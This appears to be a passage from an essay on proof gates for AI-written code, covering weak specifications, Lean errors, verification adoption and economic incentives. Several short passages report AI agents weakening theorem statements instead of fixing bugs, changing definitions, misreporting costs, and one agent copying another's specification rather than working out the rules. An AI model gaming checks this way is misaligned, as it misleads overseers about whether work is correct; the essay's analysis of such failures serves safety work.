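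They then examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs that had passed the tests in the second set. The main check turns a postcondition into a small program and tests whether that program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list might have a postcondition that accepts any number that is zero or greater, so 0 would count as a correct answer for [5, 3, 7]. Only 535 programs passed this check and the related ones, about a third of the 1,545 that counted as verified.

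The other 781 programs passed the tests but had doubtful specifications. That hardly matters for a programming exercise, but a gate uses the same specification to check the next version of the program, and a weak one may let a serious bug through.

Rules for agents can be vacuous as well. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 clauses about who may use which data applied to no request. One clause faithfully translated a rule restricting "registered private receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered.

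### Errors in translation

A translator can also turn a sensible requirement into the wrong formula. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI translators. The original text deliberately included the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator restricted x to whole numbers without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

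Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, created such an error on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version looked similar but used Lean's natural-number subtraction, which stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran accepted the proof, correctly, because the altered statement was true.

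The same slip could disable a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend 2,000 euros, and a developer writes the rule as "limit − spent ≥ 0" in natural numbers. If the agent spends 5,000 euros, Lean computes 2,000 − 5,000 as 0, so the rule still holds.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. The easier task is to produce a formal proof of a theorem that somebody has already translated correctly. The harder one is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions and statements. They gave GPT-6 Astra a correct theorem with a faulty proof and asked for that proof in Lean, but it returned a different, valid proof. They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the written proof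 needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code proves the theorem but does not show that the written argument for it is correct. That is a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the argument. It matters much less for a gate, which can accept any valid proof that the statement holds.

When an AI writes the specification, a gate depends on the harder task, which AIs have so far done poorly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a Lean user examined one book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations.

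Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number that exists only if a certain equation has no solution, and no program can decide this for every equation. The proof doesn't show how often a good AI translator would make mistakes on something as ordinary as a spending limit.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out tests for AI-written Lean code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets all three numbers be zero, which makes it false. About 38 of the 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code failed this test because the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

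Another test is whether the code compiles. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Reading a statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, and he thinks the proof's existence is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

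That reasoning works better in mathematics than it would for a gate. A mistake in the definitions often makes a deep theorem false, so no proof exists, but a mistake that weakens a safety requirement makes the proof easier to find.

### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The July 2026 bug in Lean's kernel was an error in the checker itself. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted the disproof.

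de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check part of a data type's definition, because that part disappeared while the kernel was processing it. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the forged proof exploited both. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after they received the report.

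In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that independent checkers are worthwhile, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth running, provided it is up to date.

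The trusted base is also larger than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks next to a short, nonsensical proof. The fault was in a function that cuts up text.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs after the repair, and noted that evidence for safety and security certificates would be in doubt until they did. Omissions in specifications are harder to fix than kernel bugs, because each one usually affects a single program and somebody has to notice it first.

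### Guarantees about the physical world

Specifications are hardest to write when the harm happens outside the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that nobody will get strong guarantees about the physical world soon, because proofs are about symbols. A proof that a virus is harmless would need an accurate model of the virus and the people it infects. Predicting its effects precisely would mean simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

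Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

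Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a DNA synthesis machine is the same as the one described in the proof. Someone would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect anything.

Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a specification to limit the probability of harm without requiring it to be zero. Advocates can also narrow the question to one a program can check. Biologists can't yet predict whether an arbitrary DNA sequence would hurt someone, but a program can compare the sequence with a list of known pathogens, and a proof can show that the machine rejects every match. This wouldn't stop a new pathogen, but it would make the known ones harder to obtain.

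Both replies are good, but a limit on probability is only as reliable as the model behind it. The model has to include everything that could really happen, and it may include more. A model of a delivery drone's flight might allow for gusts of up to 100 kilometres an hour. If the drone meets stronger wind, the guarantee no longer applies. But if the model allows for wind of any speed, no flight can be proved safe, so the drone never takes off.

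Engineers can measure wind, but nobody knows the limits of what a persuasive chatbot could lead a person to do. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that covers this. According to another comment on the post, much of the plan is premature, but AI could already help secure software. This middle position fits the evidence best. Many proofs about software exist, and narrow physical questions, such as whether DNA matches a list, are within reach, but Dickson is probably right about open-ended harm.

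### How competition rewards weaker specifications

If customers, insurers or the law required every AI developer to show a proof, no developer could gain by skipping the gate, but each could still gain by proving less. The earlier cost model assumed that the length of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length. Under that assumption, a developer who drops half of a specification needs a proof only a quarter as long.

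In this version of the two-firm game, which uses new invented numbers, both firms must gate their outputs but can choose the specification. A strong specification costs the firm 4 per output, brings it a private benefit of 3 and prevents harm to outsiders worth 20. A weak one costs 1, brings a benefit of 1 and prevents harm worth 2. If only one firm chooses the strong specification, it loses 2 to its rival. The table lists firm A's payoff first.

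| | B proves the strong specification | B proves the weak one |
|---|---|---|
| A proves the strong specification | −1, −1 | −3, 2 |
| A proves the weak one | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does better with the weak specification, whatever the other does. Society would gain 19 from each output held to a strong specification, but gains only 2 from each output held to a weak one.

A universal requirement can protect people less than voluntary gates do. If careful developers account for 20 per cent of expected harm and their voluntary gates prevent 90 per cent of that share, total expected harm falls by 18 per cent. If every developer is required to have a gate but each gate prevents only 10 per cent of the developer's expected harm, the total falls by only 10 per cent.

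A company could end up with weak specifications without deciding to. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) lists other tricks the system's designers had to guard against, such as changing definitions and misreporting costs. A company in a hurry has little reason to look for such changes if its products are passing the gate.

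Customers could punish weak specifications if they recognised them, but code can be called "verified" whether its specification is weak or strong. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that offers verified code. Cryspen disputed its critic's conduct and published an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Most buyers can't tell which parts of a library a proof covers, so a company that proves more may earn nothing extra for it.

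According to Keles, people trusted that the researchers behind seL4 had proved something substantial because their reputations depended on it and their peers examined the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than the same experts can examine. Keles therefore wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software verified.

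The weak specifications described so far came from oversights, prompts or deliberate experiments. They show that gates are easy to weaken, but they aren't evidence that companies have weakened them to undercut a rival. The argument that companies would do so is based on their incentives.

### What would keep specifications strong, and what it costs

A shared specification deals with the incentive most directly, because developers can't choose a weak statement to prove. Every developer of payment agents, for example, could prove the same rules about limits and refunds. Sharing also divides the work. Nethermind's *Formally verifying the security properties of intmax2* describes a fourteen-week project on a blockchain protocol, with the first seven weeks spent expressing the protocol's concepts in Lean. If twenty companies split seven weeks of work, each would contribute about two working days.

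Rivals would have to agree on a shared specification, and each has reason to argue for rules that its own product already meets. A mistake in the specification would weaken every gate that uses it. A shared specification also helps only with what many developers have in common, so a program that an AI writes for one customer still needs its own requirements.

Independent reviewers can judge those, but slowly. At an assumed rate of 100 lines an hour, the 5,600 lines of definitions in Axiom's statement would take 56 hours to read, and noticing omissions takes longer than reading. A reviewer chosen and paid by the developer also has a reason to be lenient.

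AI reviewers would cost less. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) had one agent write a formal specification of a medical study's entry rules while another wrote a program from its own reading of them. In one set-up with an older model, the two agreed on only about 13 per cent of documents. In one apparent agreement, the second agent had called the first agent's specification instead of working out the rules itself. Disagreements between the agents are useful warnings, but a person still has to settle them.

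Testers can also plant known faults in a program and see whether it still passes. If they replace a sorting function with one that returns an empty list, and the gate accepts it, the specification is too weak. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes running such tests automatically before a person reviews the specification. *DafnyCert* tries to prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. This check suits sorting, but not tasks with several good answers, such as finding a shortest route when several tie.

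Each planted fault needs its own proof attempt. A hundred attempts at eight minutes each take about 13 hours of computing, which is practical for a weekly release. But a failed attempt may mean either that the specification rules out the fault or that the prover wasn't good enough. A developer who knows the faults in advance can write a specification that rules out only those, so outside testers would need to keep some of them secret.

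Simpler checks for vacuity take almost no extra computation. Vempaty and colleagues' test for a link to the specification takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. The access-control study found its 12 empty clauses during a check it was already running. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, as they did when the translator made x a whole number. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), researchers had an efficient method of detecting vacuity by 2001, and such checks are now standard in commercial verification tools. Developers of AI agents have little excuse for leaving these checks out, but they catch only the crudest failures. The sorting specification would pass most of the checks because it does constrain the output.

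Developers can also limit who may change the trusted base. The quantum-programming project freezes its specification and runs Comparator on every submission, outside the agents' reach. In one NASA JPL project, the *Zero-Axiom Policy* allows only Lean's three built-in axioms. These rules take little computing, but they slow corrections, because someone with authority has to approve any fix to a frozen specification.

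Freezing a specification stops an agent from weakening it, but a developer that wants to prove less can freeze a weak specification from the start. Cheap technical safeguards like freezing work against careless or dishonest agents. Countering a developer's incentive to undercut rivals takes shared specifications and reviewers who don't depend on the developer, which are more expensive.

### Whether AI can write the specifications

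AI clearly makes it easier to write intermediate specifications, which state what each part of a program guarantees to the other parts. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that wrote enough of them to verify 604 of 811 targets, but only 109 of 239 in the harder Atomthreads project. Errors in these specifications are usually caught. If one is too weak, the proof of the final requirement fails, and the agent has to try again.

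Nothing similar protects the final requirement. Donaldson (2026), who spent years on formal methods, rejects an old claim that any practising engineer can easily learn to write specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent got 89.5 per cent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5 per cent faithfully. If both figures are shares of the same statements, about a third of the translations that compiled were unfaithful. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. If a judge missed the same share of unfaithful Lean translations and rejected no faithful ones, about one in every nine or ten translations it approved would still be unfaithful.

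AI-written descriptions of existing programs have a similar weakness. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a database that keeps servers coordinated, implements a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Tolmach and Klaus report that such descriptions from leading models scored near 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the real code.

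Better models will probably improve these numbers, and an AI can already suggest requirements that a person would have forgotten, such as that a sorted list must keep its duplicates. For now, AI makes drafting faster, but the likely error moves from the proof, where the checker would catch it, to the statement, which needs a careful reader. If an AI cuts the time to draft a specification from a week to an hour, review becomes most of the remaining work, and a developer trying to keep up with its rivals will be tempted to skip it.

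## When developers adopt proofs without a legal duty

Mozilla, Microsoft and Amazon have put verified code into products that millions of people use, though no law required it. This suggests that proof gates can matter even when they are voluntary. But other software with equally impressive proofs has few users, and a company that adopts one verified component can still ship everything else without a proof.

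### Verified software that few people use

The TLS protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Most developers who need it use an established library such as OpenSSL. Researchers at Microsoft and Inria, a French public research institute, spent about ten years on a verified alternative called miTLS, but it has had limited uptake. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* partly attributes this to compatibility. Programs call miTLS in a fundamentally different way from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch.

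Microsoft did use a later version of miTLS for a while. Around 2018 it was building msquic, its implementation of a new internet protocol, and its own TLS library, Schannel, didn't yet support the latest version of TLS. The msquic team therefore used miTLS for the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on keys. Once Schannel supported that version, Microsoft switched to it. According to Microsoft's retrospective on Project Everest, which developed the later miTLS, the researchers never finished verifying the handshake. The switch is therefore weak evidence of how msquic's developers would have valued a complete proof.

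The verified compiler CompCert and the microkernel seL4 have complete proofs of their main properties, but people use them mainly in a few safety-critical applications. CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because nobody has verified some of the aggressive optimisations those compilers use. seL4's proof doesn't cover running the kernel on several processor cores at once. Replacing a kernel also means replacing or adapting much of the software that runs on it. The maker of an aircraft or a medical device may accept these drawbacks because a failure could kill its customers, but most software companies have less to lose from a failure.

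Research budgets had already paid for most of the work on all three proofs, so the price of writing them probably doesn't explain why adoption was weak. Even if AI had written the same proofs for free, users would still have faced slower programs and the work of switching.

### Verified software in everyday use

Project Everest had more success with smaller pieces of software. Its cryptographic library, HACL\*, supplies about 17 of the algorithms in Firefox's security library. Mozilla's engineers could copy a few files for each algorithm they wanted, without replacing the whole library. The files contain ordinary C code with comments, so engineers who know nothing about proofs can review the code, and could maintain it if the researchers left.

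The code's style was an obstacle to adoption at first, so the researchers changed their tools to produce C that people found easier to read. They also expected few companies to accept slower cryptography in return for stronger guarantees, so they made their routines about as fast as unverified ones, or faster. Otherwise, they write, "many conversations would simply have been non-starters". Python later adopted a large part of HACL\* after a vulnerability came to light, but only once the researchers had revised the code and its proofs to handle a computer running out of memory.

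Microsoft went further in Azure, its cloud service, where many customers' virtual machines share the same physical network. A malicious message could exploit a bug in the code that reads it. Microsoft's security team looked at past vulnerabilities to find where verified code would help most. Engineers now describe each message format in a special language, and a tool called EverParse generates C code that provably reads that format safely. They wrote about 5,000 lines of descriptions, and EverParse produced 30,000 lines of C from them.

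The product teams would deploy EverParse's code only if it reduced network throughput by no more than 2 per cent and the researchers proved that it never reads the same part of a message twice. They required the proof because an attacker might change the data between reads. EverParse met both conditions, and since 2021 its code has checked the headers of every message entering or leaving this part of Azure. Whenever a Windows developer changes a format description, the build system reruns the verified generator. Microsoft has thus voluntarily adopted something close to a permanent proof gate.

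Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps its customers' virtual machines apart. Saidi, an AWS engineer, writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that all access to customer data passes through this component. The proofs show that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data. So far they cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume the hardware and compiler work correctly. Mulligan (2025), also at AWS, called the engine "a significant deployment of mechanized proof in production infrastructure" when announcing *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

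The component runs on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that the database company ClickHouse gained 36 per cent in performance when it moved to these servers from the previous generation. Most of that gain presumably comes from the new processor, so it doesn't show how much the verification slows the servers. Still, customers can get the proof without accepting slower servers than they had before.

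AWS also uses verified code to add random noise to statistics, so that no one can use them to work out facts about one person. According to a presentation by Lean's developers, this code is more than twice as fast as a comparable library at one of its main tasks. The presentation also covers SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, which the company is rewriting in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, so the verification team can work on whatever the engineers write. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If that is true of the whole project, proofs will add little delay to its releases. But cryptography is an easy case, because published standards already define what the code should compute.

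| Software | Who paid for the proofs | Who benefits | What mainly decided its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| miTLS | Microsoft and Inria | Few direct users | Poor compatibility, and a rival library already in place |
| CompCert | Mostly public research | Makers of safety-critical products | Slower programs |
| seL4 | Mostly public research | Makers of safety-critical products | Hard to substitute, and no proof for several cores |
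| HACL\* in Firefox | Microsoft, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University | Mozilla and people who use Firefox | Speed, and files that are easy to copy and maintain |
| EverParse in Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers | Little loss of speed, and easy maintenance |
| AWS isolation component | AWS | AWS and its cloud customers | AWS controls the whole system and can advertise the proof |
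| SymCrypt in Rust | Microsoft | Microsoft and users of its products | Proofs fit code that engineers already write |

In the Azure and AWS cases, the company that paid for the proofs also ran the software and could lose customers if it failed. The company could also change the code on both sides of the verified part, which made compatibility easier. Firefox is the exception, because Mozilla got most of the benefit of proofs that others had paid for.

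### Who pays for a library that everyone uses

The verified TLS library miTLS helped even people who never installed it. Its developers found flaws in a draft of the latest TLS standard, and the flaws were fixed, so OpenSSL's users benefited without paying anything. Verified libraries have a free-rider problem, because everyone who runs one benefits but each user would prefer somebody else to pay for it.

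One large user can solve the free-rider problem by funding a proof alone. Theorem estimated that verifying OpenSSL would cost $220,000. If the proof were worth $500,000 to a cloud company, the company would gain by paying the whole bill, even if thousands of others then used the proof for free.

Several large users may do worse than one, because each can wait for another to pay. Suppose k companies each gain v from a proof that costs P, and they decide separately. A company that pays is sure of v − P. A company that waits gets v unless all the others wait too. If each of the others waits with probability q, waiting is worth

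v × (1 − q^(k−1)).

The two choices are equally good when q^(k−1) = P/v. If every company waits with that probability, the chance that nobody pays is

q^k = (P/v)^(k/(k−1)).

With P = 220,000 and v = 500,000, the chance that the companies get nothing is 19 per cent for two companies and 36 per cent for five, even though the five would gain 2.5 million dollars between them. If the price fell to 22,000 dollars, the chance for five would drop to about 2 per cent. The model exaggerates the difficulty, because real companies can talk to each other and share the bill, but it gives a reason to expect cheaper proofs to help shared libraries considerably.

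A funder can also pay for proofs on everyone's behalf. Microsoft Research supported Project Everest from a fund for ambitious projects lasting three to five years. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit behind Lean started a joint project to verify Signal's software. Google DeepMind has since paid for its own proofs about Signal, which Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. Anthropic similarly donated its work on 123 open-source libraries.

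AI companies also have commercial reasons for such gifts, since the proofs show off their models. That could make them unreliable funders, because a company may not pay to keep old proofs up to date once large proofs no longer impress anyone. A large user is likely to be more dependable because it keeps needing the library. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that AWS verified a fast version of an encryption routine it uses in its own storage and database services, and added it to an open-source library. AWS also employs Lean's creator, de Moura, according to Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), although Google and Microsoft use Lean too.

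A funder who pays only for the proof could end up with another miTLS. The essay on cyber resilience recommends choosing small, widely used libraries, such as the database SQLite, and planning from the start how users will adopt the result. Funders may also have to pay to make separate proofs fit together. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says the field has dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of things like the C language and how computer memory behaves. Galois does verification work and would benefit from such funding, but the problem is real, because nobody can simply combine two proofs that make different assumptions about what the same C program does.

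### Less time spent on human review

A developer that requires proofs for its own AI-written code would bear the full cost, though other companies couldn't free-ride on the proofs. The most immediate benefit could be needing less human review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code, and reached the target after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as AI-written.

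The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. With more changes and a smaller share reviewed, the number that had no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, so the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

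The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19 to 84 per cent of changes. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects nobody has noticed yet. Still, a company with too much code to read may choose AI review over proofs, because it is cheaper, needs no specification and works on any kind of code.

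A gate could still save time that AI review doesn't. After the target was announced, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to approval. If finding a proof takes two hours but saves each change a day in the queue, the developer with the gate ships sooner than its rival. In the two-firm game, the rival penalty then becomes an advantage, and the firm would adopt the gate even with no other benefit.

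This works only if the proof can replace the review, which depends on what is changing. If an AI rewrites an encryption routine to make it faster, the specification stays the same and nobody needs to read the new code to know that it computes the right result. A new feature usually needs a new specification, which the reviewer has to read instead of the code, so the proof may not save much time. A bug fix may need a new specification too, because if a good one had already existed, the gate could have blocked the bug. At the company He and colleagues studied, new features and bug fixes grew faster than changes overall, so most of the extra work was probably a poor fit for a gate.

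Proofs also don't help engineers understand their own systems. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, describes how AI agents at the company A Place for Mom review changes in ten stages. An engineer there can ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to repair it in the middle of the night. Checking proofs before release would prevent some of those emergencies but wouldn't make the rest easier to handle.

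### Competition to skip the checking

This volume of code also tempts companies to check less. Murray explains why in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management about research by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. AI makes work cheap to produce but not as cheap to judge, and under competitive pressure, some companies deploy systems before people have fully checked them. Catalini compares the hidden risk to a debt that eventually comes due.

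A manager who skips checking gets the extra output this month, while a resulting breach may come years later, when somebody else is in charge. The company that He and colleagues studied set its target in merged changes, so the target counted the extra output but not the lost human review. A manager judged on such a target has no reason to ask for a check that holds changes back.

Catalini and colleagues also call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistake. A proof checker avoids this when it tests the steps of a proof. But if one AI writes both the code and the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof can still pass.

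### Breaches, customers and liability

Preventing breaches gives a developer a private reason to gate only if it pays for some of the damage. Let λ be the share of external harm that contracts or courts make the developer pay for. In the two-firm game, the private benefit was 3 and the external harm 20, so a firm gates when

c + r < 3 + 20λ.

With the expensive proof (c = 5 and r = 4), the firm gates only if λ is above 30 per cent. With the cheaper one (c = 2 and r = 4), 15 per cent is enough. When c and r are both 1, the firm gates without any liability.

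Customers can raise λ through contracts, or raise the private benefit by refusing to buy ungated software. Microsoft's product teams did something similar internally when they insisted on an extra proof before deploying EverParse. AWS uses its proofs to reassure customers, listing them in a presentation (AWS, 2026) alongside a review by an outside security company and legally binding limits on what its staff can access. It also plans to let third parties inspect the component's code and proofs, which would help buyers tell a strong specification from a weak one.

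Catalini expects more companies to compete this way and calls it "liability as a service". A company that understands the risks of its AI could charge customers to cover their losses, and a gate would make this cheaper to provide. But a contract normally protects only the people who sign it. A hospital can demand compensation if its AI supplier leaks its records, but the patients in those records took no part in negotiating the contract.

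Insurance is also a limited incentive, because an insurer can discount gated software only by as much as it expects to save in claims. If the developer would never have to compensate strangers harmed by its AI, preventing that harm saves the insurer nothing. Insurance could still encourage gates by turning the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly premium that managers notice. The insurer would need experts who can judge specifications, since a discount for any "verified" product would also reward vacuous proofs.

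Very large harms weaken all of these incentives. A company worth $1 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage, so λ is at most about 2 per cent even if a court holds the company fully responsible.

### What AI developers and their customers did in 2026

Interest in proofs grew quickly among AI developers in 2026. Keles names Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, among those discussing formal verification, along with leading developers of the coding agents Codex and Cursor and the chief executive of the web company Vercel. Much of this activity is meant to find bugs rather than to block outputs that lack proofs. For example, Cherny had Claude restate one of Anthropic's packages in Lean.

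The larger proof projects also differ from gates. Anthropic and Theorem verified libraries that people already used, and Chaudhuri and colleagues worked on Signal's existing code without changing it. In Google DeepMind's project, the researchers accepted a proof only after Lean had checked it against an approved specification. This check is a gate on proofs within the project, but it doesn't determine which of Google's AI outputs reach the public.

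Bug-finding could reduce the demand for gates. Suppose a full gate would bring a developer a private benefit of 3 at a cost of 2, and an hour of formal bug-finding brings 2 of that benefit at a cost of 0.5. After fixing the bugs, the developer would gain only 1 more from the gate at a further cost of perhaps 1.5, so the developer stops. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model is also useful for generating tests before anyone completes a proof, which gives the developer another benefit without a gate. The public loses more than the developer does from stopping early, since the remaining bugs may be the ones that mainly hurt other people.

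The clearest cases of companies requiring proofs before they deploy code are Microsoft's EverParse and, for the operations it covers, AWS's isolation component. Neither company introduced its requirement because of AI, but Microsoft's researchers have since built AI agents that help write EverParse's format descriptions. A verified generator turns these descriptions into code, so a mistake in one, whether by a person or an AI, may make the code read the wrong format but won't introduce the memory errors that attackers exploit.

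A small trial in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) comes closer to a gate for AI-written code. Eisele added formal checks to the usual tests for an inventory program, where a typical rule is that stock never falls below zero. Eisele wanted a clear way to decide whether to accept a coding agent's changes that would still apply after the conversation with the agent ended. The approach is right for a gate, but the trial was one engineer's experiment with one rule.

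Ordinary software companies had mostly avoided proofs. In May, Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still too expensive for most production use. By September, the software consultancy Tweag (2026) saw that attitude changing, but noted that until recently most projects had concluded they couldn't recover the cost of formal methods. Prices fell so fast during the year that many companies may not have had time to reconsider, so their past reluctance is weak evidence about what they will do next.

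### Which outputs developers have reason to gate

A developer has the strongest reason of its own to adopt a gate when it or its paying customers suffer most of the harm, and when one specification covers many outputs. The table applies both tests to some typical outputs. The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Output | Who suffers most if it goes wrong | Can one specification cover many outputs? | Private case for a gate |
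|---|---|---|---|
| Faster version of an encryption routine | The developer and its customers | Yes, from a published standard | Strong |
| Code that separates cloud customers | Customers, who can leave | Yes | Strong |
| Payment from the developer's own account | The developer | Yes, a spending limit | Strong |
| New feature in a business application | The developer and its customers | Seldom | Weak while specifications are costly |
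| Program that stores strangers' medical records | The patients | Partly | Weak without liability |
| Agent action that could attack outside computers | Their owners | Partly | Weak until an attack causes a scandal |
| Advice that could help someone make a pathogen | The public | No | Very weak |

A legal duty may be unnecessary for the first three. AWS didn't need one to verify its isolation component, and a company has good reason to stop an agent from emptying the company's bank account. New features are different because specifications are the main obstacle, and a company would hesitate to require proofs before releasing them even if it bore all the harm itself.

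Strangers bear most of the harm from the last three, but a developer may still adopt a gate voluntarily. Suppose a faulty agent action would cause expected harm of 20, of which the developer bears 1. If a gate prevents nearly all of that harm and costs 0.1 in computing and lost customers, the developer will use it. A simple check on where an agent may send requests could cost that little. But if a stronger check blocked many useful actions and cost 2, the developer would refuse it, even though it would spare other people almost ten times that much harm.

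## What a legal mandate could add and where it could fail

A law that required every developer to use a proof gate would remove the rival penalty, because no competitor could win customers by skipping the gate. It would also make developers prevent harm to strangers, which they often have little private reason to pay for.

These two effects need different amounts of enforcement. If rivalry is all that keeps developers from adopting a gate, they would welcome the law, and each would have good reason to report a competitor that broke it. But when developers would lose more from a gate than they gain even if everyone complies, they would be better off if they all quietly evaded the law, so a regulator couldn't expect much help from the industry.

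### When developers would welcome a law

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyzes when competition makes developers release AI too early. In its model, two firms each choose whether to deploy immediately or test first. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm that deploys before its rival keeps a larger share of the later market, perhaps because data from its users improve the product or because customers find it hard to switch.

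Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs its maker 100, and a product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. The firms use similar methods, so both products are safe or both are unsafe. Testing takes the whole first period and always finds any fault. If only one firm deploys early, it keeps 80 per cent of the market in the second period. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow from Choi and colleagues' formulas. Firm A's payoff is listed first.

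| | B tests first | B deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 22.5, 22.5 | 9, 26 |
| A deploys at once | 26, 9 | 17.5, 17.5 |

A firm that deploys alone loses 10 on average in the first period (45 − 55). It then has a 45 per cent chance of earning 80, which is worth 36, so it expects to earn 26 in total. That is more than the 22.5 it would get if both firms tested. Each firm therefore deploys immediately whatever the other does, and both end up with 17.5. A law that made them test first would leave both better off, even without counting any benefit to the public. A proof gate that took as long as the testing would have the same effect.

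If the early firm kept only 70 per cent of the market, deploying alone would bring in 21.5, and neither firm would want to move first. But if one expected the other to deploy, it would deploy too, because it would get 17.5 by deploying and only 13.5 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". In this example, it can happen when the early firm's share is between about 61 and 72 per cent. Within that range, an agreement between the firms could hold without penalties because neither would gain by breaking it, but above 72 per cent somebody would have to enforce the rule.

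Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period. That is reasonable for a chatbot on the firm's own servers, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for a check before release is stronger when the harm can't be contained by withdrawing the product.

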